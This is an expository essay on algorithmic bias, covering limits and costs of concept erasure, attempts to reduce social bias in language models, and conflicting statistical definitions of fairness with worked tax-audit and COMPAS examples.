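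*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information about an embedding X can be kept when an attribute A is completely erased from it. The paper assumes that there are finitely many possible embeddings, that they outnumber the groups defined by A, that no embedding occurs in two groups, and that the eraser uses only the embedding. Under these assumptions, perfect erasure is always possible, and the erased embedding Z keeps at most H(X|A) of information about X, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. Because Z contains no information about A, any information it contains about X must come from the part of X that A does not determine.

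Suppose a company's staff is half men and half women, half of each sex is junior and half is senior, and the embedding records only sex and seniority, which is two bits of information. An eraser can give all junior staff one code and all senior staff another. The new code contains no information about sex and keeps one bit, seniority, which is the most any eraser can keep after removing sex completely.

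Now suppose that 80% of the women are junior, while the men are still evenly split. Seniority now gives some information about sex, so the eraser has to hide part of it. It could code a random three-eighths of the junior women as senior, so that half of each sex has each code. No program could then tell men from women, but 60% of the women coded as senior would really be junior. This keeps about 0.62 bits on average, below the limit, H(X|A), of about 0.86. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* explains that the limit can't be reached when the groups' distributions differ in this way, though perfect erasure is still possible.

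The method also requires the distribution of embeddings in each group. In simulations with known distributions, it hid the attribute perfectly, and it also reached the limit when the groups' distributions matched. For real embeddings, which may contain thousands of numbers, developers have to estimate the distributions from a sample, so the guarantee is no longer exact.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one neural network to compress an embedding and a second to rebuild the original from the compressed version. The second network also receives the person's gender, so the compressed version doesn't have to include it, and a penalty discourages the first network from including it. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the compressed version is independent of gender, the compressed version keeps everything in the embedding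 except gender. The proof assumes that everything else in the embedding is unrelated to gender, which they acknowledge is idealised. This assumption would be false for the company in the last example, where women were more often junior.

### What erasure costs

Researchers often measure how much useful information is lost when they erase gender by using Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 web biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. They erase gender from the biographies' embeddings, then train one program to recover gender and another to predict profession. The figures below are for embeddings from BERT, an older language model. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured the first five rows, and Simai and colleagues measured the last three, which are approximate.

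| Method | Gender identified correctly | Profession identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 53.5% | 33.5% |
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| KRaM, an earlier nonlinear method | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, Saillenfest and Lemberger's method | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, using profession labels | 56% | 61% |
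| Simai and colleagues' method | 56% | 74% |

LEACE barely lowers accuracy on professions here because a neural network can still detect gender almost as well as before. Among methods that do hide gender, the loss of accuracy has fallen from almost 29 percentage points with KRaM to about 6 with Simai and colleagues' method, which also does not need profession labels.

The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because how accurately gender can be predicted depends on how hard the researchers try to recover it. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's test, predictions made after applying KRaM came within 3 points of guessing. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried several kinds of program and reported the one that recovered gender best. The best of the earlier methods they tested, which included KRaM, fell 8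 points short of complete erasure on the biographies and 14 points short on embeddings that had been tuned to predict professions. A low figure therefore shows only that the programs tested so far could not find the attribute.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the attribute and the task are really associated. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women would succeed in a job. A model whose input is independent of sex must accept the same share of each group. If it accepts 60%, it makes at least 30 errors among the women, and if it accepts 30%, it makes at least 30 among the men. Any other share also produces at least 30 errors in total, so even a perfect model with a perfect eraser can be correct for at most 170 of the 200 people, or 85%.

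Most erasers fall well below such a ceiling, and better embeddings can bring them closer to it. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator reduced accuracy on professions less when the embeddings came from the newer models DeepSeek and LLaMA than when they came from BERT. With DeepSeek embeddings and profession labels, nearly complete erasure reduced accuracy only a little. They suggest that the trade-off may reflect what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a link in the real world. This seems right for the gap between an eraser's accuracy and the ceiling, but no embedding can raise the ceiling.

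The accuracy lost to erasure also depends on the sample used to fit the eraser. Akbari and colleagues erased race from tweets labelled happy or sad, using dialect as a stand-in for race. When they chose the sample so that 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, erasure reduced accuracy more than it did with a balanced sample. A company with a skewed set of files may therefore lose more accuracy when it erases an attribute than one whose files represent its applicants well.

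### Erasing within each outcome

The methods described so far hide an attribute across the whole population. A company might instead want to hide it among people with the same outcome, so that once you know whether an applicant would succeed, a model's score reveals nothing more about their sex. He and colleagues call this task-conditional erasure and prove that it conflicts with erasure across the whole population.

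Suppose again that 60% of men and 30% of women would succeed, and that a model gives an average score of 10 to people who would succeed and 0 to people who would fail, whatever their sex. Men then average 6 and women 3, so the score is a clue to sex in the population as a whole. An eraser that hides sex in the whole population has to equalise these averages, for example by adding 3 points to every woman's score. But women who would succeed then average 13, while men who would succeed average 10, so the score becomes a clue to sex among people with the same outcome.

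The general proof works the same way. Let β be the difference between the two groups' success rates, and let a and b be the average scores of people who succeed and people who fail. If these averages are the same for both groups, the groups' overall averages differ by β × (a − b). Erasure across the population requires this difference to be zero, so either the groups succeed equally often or the average score doesn't distinguish success from failure. He and colleagues prove a similar result for full independence, so a more powerful eraser would not avoid the conflict.

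He and colleagues tested the consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung. They measured how often a program ranked a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one, where guessing would give 50%. After they applied LEACE to the embeddings, the program did so 80% of the time. When it compared patients with the same diagnosis, it was right 77% of the time, down from 87% before erasure, so the embeddings still revealed more than the diagnosis did. An auditor who saw only the 80% figure might miss this, because someone who knew only the diagnosis could reach 89%.

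LEACE also made collapsed lungs harder to detect. A linear program's score for this task, measured in the same way, fell from 91% to 73%. He and colleagues then changed LEACE to remove only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. The score recovered to 86.5%, and among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was no easier to find than after ordinary LEACE. Neural networks could still find the tube after either version. Another published method, which subtracts the average difference between the groups, made the tube easier for a neural network to find among patients with the same diagnosis than with no erasure.

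The new version helped mainly because chest tubes and collapsed lungs so often occur together. On 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, most of them only weakly associated, the average gain was small and not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Erasing within each outcome also requires enough examples of every combination, and the hospital had only about 170 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

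Task-conditional erasure preserves any association between the attribute and the recorded outcome. This makes sense for the X-rays, because doctors insert tubes to treat collapsed lungs. It makes less sense for the engineering company if managers turned down capable women, because it would then preserve the link between being a man and being hired. Erasure across the whole population would remove that link, but it would also remove any real difference in qualifications.

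### What exact erasure proves

Bias can be removed completely under some definitions, because erasure can be exact. LEACE makes the group averages exactly equal on the data used to fit it, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives conditions under which perfect erasure is possible. If the standard is that no linear program can recover sex from a given set of embeddings, a developer can meet it in full and check the result. This is a good reply to the claim that developers can only ever reduce bias, no matter how they define it.

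But each result covers only the attribute the developer chose to erase. Hiding two attributes separately does not hide their combination. Suppose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men apply to a company, and each applicant's embedding contains a single number, which is 1 for Black women and white men and 0 for everyone else. The number reveals nothing about sex alone or ethnicity alone, but anyone who knows that an applicant is Black can infer their sex from it. A developer could erase the four-way combination instead, but each added trait makes the groups smaller and their distributions harder to estimate.

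The guarantee also applies only to the embeddings that the developer edited. If the developer erases sex from the embedding of a CV but gives the model the applicant's postcode and previous employer separately, the model may be able to infer sex from those. A recruiter who sees the applicant's name next to the score may also be able to infer it.

Hiding an attribute also does not ensure that a model works equally well for everyone. At its strongest settings, LEOPARD reduced the accuracy of recovering gender from the biographies to 54.1%, within a point of guessing. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared how often a classifier correctly identified the profession of women and men in the same job. The typical gap was 15.6 percentage points before erasure and 8.2 afterwards. Remaining traces of gender may explain some of this gap, but removing them all would not guarantee closing it. Saillenfest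 and Lemberger warn against treating their method as a definitive solution to bias, and Simai and colleagues write that concept erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

Erasure does not correct the labels either, and when the labels are wrong it can make an unfair decision worse. In the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients were 12% of all patients and 17.7% of those the software selected for extra care. In the researchers' simulated correction, they were 46.5% of those selected. If the hospital had kept cost as the label but made the software's inputs completely independent of race, the software would have selected Black and White patients at the same rate, and the Black share would have fallen from 17.7% to about 12%.

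## How far bias in language models has been reduced

Concept erasure removes one attribute that a developer has chosen. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write about any subject and any kind of person, so nobody can list in advance every bias they might show. This makes them a good test of the view that developers can reduce bias but never eliminate it.

### Where developers can intervene

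Each stage of building and using a language model offers a chance to correct bias. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller collection to change how it behaves. Once the model is in use, people steer it with written instructions, called prompts.

Before pretraining, developers can filter the text or change how often it mentions each group. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. Filtering out toxic language made the models write less of it, but also made them worse at identifying it. Rebalancing how often groups appear is also difficult. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example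 of a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as US labour statistics do. Giving women the same share of the training pictures isn't enough, and no known training method produces the intended result. Controlled experiments on pretraining data are rare because each one requires training a new model from scratch.

Before pretraining or fine-tuning, developers can also swap group terms in the training data, so that "the engineer said he would review the code" becomes "the engineer said she would review the code". Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pretraining, and it seems to change what models write. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". The completions from nearly all the models without fine-tuning clearly favoured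 the speaker's group and disparaged others, but those from only some of the fine-tuned models did.

Corrections made at the time of use do not change the model itself. Biderman and colleagues recall that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men when users asked for a CEO, and that OpenAI responded by secretly adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. *Could you be wrong* (2025) tries a follow-up question instead. ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own stereotyped word associations when the user asked whether it could be wrong, but this method helps only people who think to ask.

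### Corrected text, uncorrected models

Görge and colleagues tested whether correcting bias in a text also corrects it in a model fine-tuned on that text. They started with 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) from news, web pages and Wikipedia. Of the words that referred to men or women, 72% were male. They removed 13,452 sentences containing strongly worded stereotypes, then changed male terms to female ones in about 80,000 others, using a language model to check the grammar and facts of each new sentence. These changes reduced the gap between the male share and an even split from 21.6 percentage points to 8.

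A simpler method that skipped these checks changed more than twice as many sentences but left a gap of 12.1 points. A human reviewer approved 77% of the careful method's decisions and 40% of the simple one's. Religion was much harder to balance, because writers seldom mention it unless it matters to the sentence. Changing "he" to "she" often leaves a sentence plausible, but replacing "Muslim" with "Buddhist" in a report about Ramadan makes it false. The careful method reduced the imbalance between religions by only 7%. The simple method reduced it by 47%, but the reviewer approved 6% of its decisions.

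Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on the text corrected for gender. Many earlier studies had compared such models only with the originals. This study also compared them with versions fine-tuned on a similar amount of uncorrected text, which changes how the results can be interpreted. The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. BBQ is a test made up of questions about people that often can't be answered from the text provided, and a score of 0 means no lean towards stereotypes. The other columns come from 2,000 completions of phrases such as "The nurse is a", and 50% would be an even split.

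| Version of the model | BBQ score | Female share of gendered words, stereotypically female jobs | Male share of gendered words, stereotypically male jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.112 | 71% | 79% |
| Fine-tuned on uncorrected text | 0.016 | 60% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned on corrected text | 0.077 | 74% | 47% |

The corrected text seems to have reduced bias on BBQ by about a third relative to the original model. But the uncorrected text reduced it far more, so the improvement can't be credited to the correction. The corrected text clearly lowered the male share for stereotypically male jobs, to about half, but it also raised the female share for stereotypically female jobs. In the smallest model, the female share rose from 78% to 95% for female jobs and from 36% to 65% for male ones, so the bias for male jobs was about as large as before but in the opposite direction.

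Görge and colleagues suggest several reasons. The fine-tuning text was tiny compared with the pretraining text, and removing stereotypes from it gave the model little that contradicted the ones it had already learned. The swaps also went only from male to female, which added female engineers to the text but no male nurses. This last reason fits the table well, and a developer could fix it by swapping in both directions. The experiment is therefore better evidence against this correction than against correcting data in general. Biderman and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning, which would be a deeper problem.

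### Reducing one stereotype and worsening another

Even a correction that works on its target may do damage elsewhere. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for such damage using a test called StereoSet, which offers three ways to continue a sentence. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", one continuation says that he doesn't speak English, another that he went to college and is a teacher, and the third that dogs have funny tails. The stereotype score S is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than its opposite, so the ideal is 50. The language score L is the percentage in which it gives one of the two sensible continuations a higher probability than the irrelevant one. The test combines them as

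overall score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Chand and colleagues applied four techniques to ten models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Two techniques subtract a direction associated with the bias from the model's internal representations, much as LEACE does. Another edits the model itself, and the last adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The researchers used each technique to target gender, race, religion and profession in turn, for a total of 160 experiments, and measured all four kinds of bias each time. The overall score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 33 of the 160 experiments (20.6%). Scores for the untargeted biases worsened significantly in 151 of 480 measurements (31.5%). For example, targeting race lowered the average score for profession by 3.2 points.

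Their explanation is that models do not store gender, race and religion separately. In Western text, discussions of religion often involve ethnicity and gender roles, so changing how a model treats one can disturb how it treats the others.

The overall score can fall even when a model becomes less stereotyped. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If a correction lowers S to 55 but also lowers L to 75, the score falls to 67.5. The 31.5% therefore includes both new bias and ordinary damage to the model's language. Chand and colleagues also compared stereotype scores alone and found many cases in which stereotyping fell in the targeted category but rose in another, so some of the harm was new bias. The results for religion rest on just 78 examples, so a few changed answers can look like a large effect.

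The harm may also depend on the technique and the size of the model. Editing the model lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of runs, compared with 35% to 45% for the other techniques, though its results varied most. Smaller models generally lost more of their language ability. These results show that corrections often interact, but not that every correction to a larger model must cause harm.

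### Passing a test without changing behaviour

A model can also pass a test for a bias and still show that bias in another task. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard tests. On BBQ questions with too little information to answer, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. They then adapted a psychological test of implicit bias, meaning associations that people may show even when they sincerely reject prejudice. The model is given a list of words and must write one of two names or group labels beside each.

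Suppose the names are Julia and Ben, and the list has seven words about home and seven about work. The score is the share of home words paired with Julia plus the share of work words paired with Ben, minus 1. A model that follows the stereotype every time scores 1, and one that pairs words at random scores about 0. If Julia gets six of the home words and Ben gets five of the work words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.57.

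Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found biased associations for 19. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black". Because a model can reproduce a stereotype when pairing words without acting on it, the researchers also asked the models to make decisions. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed that "women are bad at managing people", but when asked to assign a married couple to two workshops, it tended to assign Julia to the wedding workshop and Ben to the management workshop. The models' decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than their associations.

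Fine-tuning may even contribute to this gap. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that training models to follow human values can increase implicit bias by making them less aware of race. If a model does not represent "black" as referring to race, its training against racist answers may have no effect.

Having a model reason in writing before it answers can reduce its measured bias. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes. Reasoning cut the average score from 0.59 to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.1, but only from 0.52 to 0.49 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it made no difference to Llama 3.3. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, although the two models may differ in other ways. Reasoning had almost no effect on associations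 with skin tone. Apsel and Jones suggest that this is because "dark" and "light" also have negative and positive meanings unrelated to people. If so, a high score on the test does not always indicate prejudice.

Bias scores can also improve for reasons that have little to do with behaviour. Fine-tuning can teach a model the neutral answer to a familiar kind of question. A model can also score better by declining to answer, as some compressed models did. In *SocioEval* (2026), a test of bias about social class, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 1 biased answer out of 240 and Mistral's small model gave 81, but Anthropic's models also refused often. Opposite biases can also cancel out. A model that always prefers stereotypes about women and always rejects those about men would get a perfect StereoSet score of 50 if the test had equal numbers of both.

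### Tests of newer models

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. On the BBQ test, the models nearly always gave the neutral answer about gender and work, so their scores barely differed. But when they wrote descriptions of people in various occupations, they followed gender stereotypes, with an average score of +0.57 on a scale where 0 is neutral. When they had to choose between equally qualified male and female candidates, the average was −0.37, meaning they picked the woman about 68% of the time. Between candidates from elite and working-class backgrounds, they chose the working-class one in 273 of 278 decisions.

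These tests are small, with 12 to 40 questions each on gender, and Guey and colleagues rebuilt them instead of running the original software. The most biased models also differed from test to test. Still, the difference in the direction of bias is large enough to matter. An employer who used one of these models might get job advertisements biased towards men and choices between applicants biased towards women.

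The most encouraging result comes from medicine, where doctors have often undertreated the pain of patients from ethnic minorities. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, 56 descriptions of patients in pain. They changed only the patient's race and sex, either stating them or changing the name, and compared each answer with the one for a White man. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about 69 of their 1,386 comparisons look significant. After correcting for this, they found no significant differences.

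A lack of significant differences could mean that a study was too small, so Young and Matthews also calculated how large a difference their data could rule out. For ratings of pain on a scale from 0 to 10, they ruled out average differences of more than one point. On 50 cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 comparisons were within a quarter of a point. In the first part of their study, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids, which would be serious for patients.

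Evidence on hiring is mixed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage using applications that differed only in the name. According to Young and Matthews, none of its 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction, and switching from rating applicants to ranking them had about as much effect as the applicants' demographic group. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which several models gave higher scores to female names and lower scores to Black men's names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used anonymised CVs with subtle cultural clues. The 18 models it tested tended to put the eight groups in a similar order, with agreement between 0.42 and 0.73, where 1 is complete agreement. As with the engineering company's files, the models still used the remaining clues after the obvious ones were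 removed.

### When models learn from model-written text

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, which could feed bias back into the data. Suppose women are 30% of the engineers in human-written text, and each model reduces the share in its training data by a third. A model trained only on the human text will then produce text in which women are 20% of the engineers. If the next model learns from equal amounts of human and model-written text, women will be 25% of the engineers in its training data and about 17% in its output. After several rounds of the same mix, the share settles at 22.5% in the data and 15% in the output. Without the human text, the share would fall by a third each round and approach zero.

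A model that reproduced the share exactly would cause no drift, and one that over-corrected would push it the other way. Filtering could strengthen the loop if developers used a language model to select training text, because the model might favour model-written text over human writing. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that models choosing between products or academic papers preferred descriptions written by a language model more often than people did. The size of this effect on training is unknown, and Biderman and colleagues say it remains unclear whether synthetic text compounds bias or only makes it harder to detect.

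### The argument that bias can only be reduced

The argument that bias can't be completely removed from language models has four premises: a model could have an unlimited number of biases, tests cover only some of them, correcting one can affect others, and the world keeps changing. If all four are true, developers can reduce the biases they know about but can never remove all bias.

There is good evidence that the list of possible biases is open-ended. Few people would have thought to test for a preference for machine-written prose before language models existed. Young and Matthews also cite a study of emergency care in which a patient's homelessness or psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, while race and insurance status did not. But a model may not have every possible bias, and many of the biases it does have are too small to matter. A company that uses a model for one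 task can also limit what the model sees. A model that only checks whether an applicant holds a valid licence has few ways to be biased.

Tests cover only some biases, as the results for GPT-4 showed, but their coverage can be improved. A hospital could take a random sample of its real cases, change only the patient's recorded race, and see how often the model's decision changes. If it never changed in 3,000 cases, the hospital could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The hospital would not need to imagine every situation, but it would still have to choose which attributes to change. The test would also miss bias based on proxies such as dialect or address.

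The third premise is often true. Chand and colleagues found frequent side effects, and in Görge and colleagues' experiment, correcting the bias toward male engineers increased the bias toward female nurses. But Chand and colleagues found no significant worsening in more than two-thirds of their measurements of untargeted biases. Developers can also measure several biases at once and reject any correction that makes one of them unacceptable. Interactions between biases make an acceptable correction harder to find, but not necessarily impossible.

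Both the world and the models change. Words acquire new meanings, and Chand and colleagues acknowledge that StereoSet reflects the stereotypes of modern English-speaking cultures. In the pain study, the share of responses giving the White male patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings, so an old test result may be a poor guide to a new version. The remedy is to test again after each change, as engineers do with other equipment. This costs money but is possible.

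The argument's premises support only the conclusion that nobody can show a general-purpose language model is free of every bias. A developer may still be able to bring a specific bias below a meaningful threshold and keep it there. The pain ratings are the best example of a bias below such a threshold. If a difference of less than one point would not affect treatment, these models met the standard for the groups and cases tested. There is less evidence that a bias can be kept below a threshold, because that requires repeated tests of the same system over time.

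### Whether bias is disappearing or moving

If bias were falling steadily towards zero, newer models would show less of it on most tests, including tests that developers had not trained them to pass. If it were only shifting from one form to another, improvements on some tests would come with new or reversed biases on others.

Language models have become less biased on particular measures. In an earlier study, GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated some groups of patients significantly differently in cases written by clinicians. Models tested on the same cases in 2026 showed no detectable difference. Leading models also give neutral answers to direct questions to which some weaker models still give biased answers.

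The broader results do not show steady progress. Guey and colleagues also tested six older or smaller models, which scored as more biased than the leading ones on only two of the six tests they could compare. The leading models still produce stereotypes when they write freely, and some of their forced choices are now biased in the opposite direction. No study has run a broad set of tests on many generations of models, so we can't say whether total bias has fallen, or even how to add it up. The evidence so far fits a mixed account, in which developers have greatly reduced the biases that are easiest to ask about, while others have persisted, reversed or appeared in different tasks.

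## Statistical definitions of fairness and why they conflict

Some of the tests of bias described so far measure how often a model selects people from each group, and others measure how often it is wrong about them. Each measure can serve as a definition of fairness, and the same predictions can be fair by one definition and unfair by another.

### One set of predictions, several definitions

Suppose a tax office has a model that flags tax returns for audit. To test it, the office audits 600 returns from group A and 600 from group B, whether or not the model flagged them, and finds out which ones understate income. The base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted condition is true, is 50% in A and 20% in B.

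| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Understated and flagged | 210 | 84 |
| Understated but not flagged (false negative) | 90 | 36 |
| Accurate but flagged (false positive) | 140 | 56 |
| Accurate and not flagged | 160 | 424 |
| All returns | 600 | 600 |

Most statistical definitions of fairness take a share from a table like this and require it to be the same in both groups.

| Requirement | Share that must be equal | Group A | Group B | Complaint it answers |
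|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Flagged returns, out of all returns | 350/600 = 58% | 140/600 = 23% | The model singles out one group. |
| Equal error rates (false positive rate) | Flagged returns, out of accurate ones | 140/300 = 47% | 56/480 = 12% | Honest people in one group run a higher risk of an audit. |
| Equal error rates (false negative rate) | Missed returns, out of understated ones | 90/300 = 30% | 36/120 = 30% | Cheats in one group get away with it more often. |
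| Equal false discovery rates | Accurate returns, out of flagged ones | 140/350 = 40% | 56/140 = 40% | Flags on one group are wrong more often. |
| Equal false positive share | Accurate but flagged returns, out of all returns | 140/600 = 23% | 56/600 = 9% | Mistaken audits burden one group more than the other. |

The model has equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates but fails the other tests. An honest taxpayer in A is four times as likely to face an audit as one in B, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

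Calibration requires a given score to mean the same probability in each group, so that it doesn't exaggerate the risk for one of them. If a model gives some returns a score of 0.6, then 60% of those returns should be understated in each group. Suppose the tax office's model has only two scores, one for flagged returns and one for the rest. Flagged returns are understated 60% of the time in both groups, but unflagged returns are understated 36% of the time in A (90/250) and 8% in B (36/460). No single score for unflagged returns could be right for both groups, so the model is not calibrated.

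The names of error rates are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the share of positive predictions that are wrong, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. Using that definition in this example would hide the whole disparity between honest taxpayers in the two groups, because 40% of positive predictions are wrong in both.

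A model that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity, because it would flag 50% of A and 20% of B. The false positive share can be equal across groups even when honest people face unequal risks. If a model mistakenly flagged 60 people in each group, the share would be 10% in both. But A has 300 honest taxpayers and B has 480, so an honest person's risk of being flagged would be 20% in A and 12.5% in B.

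### Individual and causal definitions

All these requirements concern group totals, so a model can satisfy them while treating two nearly identical taxpayers in opposite ways. In 2012 Dwork and colleagues introduced individual fairness, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) summarises as the rule that similar individuals should receive similar predictions. In the usual mathematical version, somebody first defines a distance between any two people, and the model's probabilities of flagging them may differ by no more than that distance.

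The main difficulty is choosing the distance, which determines who counts as similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank that rejects a Black applicant and accepts a white one because the white applicant earns more. If income counts as a relevant difference, the bank has treated different people differently. But some philosophers argue that lower income is part of what it is to be Black in an unequal society, in which case the applicants may be alike. Cutoffs also cause problems, because people who score 0.499 and 0.501 are almost the same but get opposite decisions. Small, Sokol and colleagues point out in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* that correcting a model to treat groups equally conflicts with individual fairness when the correction contains sudden jumps like this.

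Under causal definitions, a decision is fair if the person would have received the same decision had their protected attribute been different. Researchers cannot test this by changing only that attribute in the person's file, because other entries might have been different too. If a woman who applied to the engineering company had been a man, her school might have steered her towards engineering, and her degree and work history might have been different. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to describe it with a causal model, and whether the decision counts as fair depends on the model's assumptions.

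Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, doubt that anyone can separate sex from its supposed effects. If part of being male in a society is being likely to study mathematics, then a program that favours mathematics graduates already uses sex, even if its data has no column for sex. Weinberger replies that researchers can still study the effects of signals of sex or race, as in experiments that change only the name on a CV.

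### Why unequal base rates force unequal errors

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the base rate ties the statistical measures together. Let p be the base rate, FPR the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are right. Out of N people, pN have the condition, and the model correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the condition gives

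FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the tax example, PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups, so the product of the last two terms is 0.4/0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.47. In group A, where half the returns are understated, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the false positive rate is 47%. In group B, where a fifth are understated, p/(1 − p) is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the false positive rate is 12%. Any model with the same PPV and FNR in these groups would have the same false positive rates.

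The office could require equal error rates instead, but then flags would be less reliable in group B. With a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, the model would flag 210 understated and 60 accurate returns in A, and 84 understated and 96 accurate ones in B. A flag would be correct 78% of the time in A but only 47% of the time in B.

The same arithmetic explains a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, answered that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both were right. Among them, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants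 reoffended. If PPV and FNR had been equal for both groups, those base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which by the formula raises their false positive rate further.

Unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. Suppose a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence. By Chouldechova's reasoning, among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of two groups would differ by 12 months multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. With rates of 47% and 12%, the difference is 4.2 months.

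The formula uses recorded base rates, so label bias in arrest records may account for part of the 12-point difference and therefore some of the conflict.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give scores. They require the scores to be calibrated within each group. They also require the average score to be the same in both groups among people who have the condition, and the same in both groups among people who do not. A model can meet all these requirements only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect.

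A short calculation shows why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let a be the average score of people with the condition and b the average score of people without it, and suppose that a and b are the same in both groups. Then p = pa + (1 − p)b, which rearranges to

b = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)

With the tax office's base rates, b must equal 1 − a in group A but a quarter of 1 − a in group B. Both can be true only if a is 1 and b is 0, so everyone with the condition scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0. The theorem applies to any method of producing scores, including human judgement.

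When base rates are equal, a model can satisfy the requirements by giving everyone the same score, but this would not help a tax office decide whom to audit. Developers cannot create this exception just by editing their data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups' base rates were equal. Traditional measures then showed parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies.

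Demographic parity conflicts with the other requirements too. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration at every cutoff. Calibrated scores average 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so they cannot satisfy demographic parity at every cutoff. In He and colleagues' proof, hiding an attribute across the whole population conflicts with hiding it within each outcome. Demographic parity conflicts with equal error rates for the same reason.

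Smola and Smola also prove that passing any finite list of such tests cannot certify a model as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will show a difference. This conclusion depends on counting every difference between groups as potential unfairness, which few people would accept. The theorem is still a good reason not to treat passing a set of tests as proof of fairness.

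### What the theorems leave possible

These results rule out exact equality on every measure at once, but improving one measure doesn't have to worsen another. Suppose better information lets the tax office's model drop half of its mistaken flags in each group and keep all its correct ones. Flags would then be right 75% of the time in both groups, up from 60%. The gap in false positive rates would shrink from 35 percentage points to 17.5, and the gap in the share of returns flagged from 35 points to 28.

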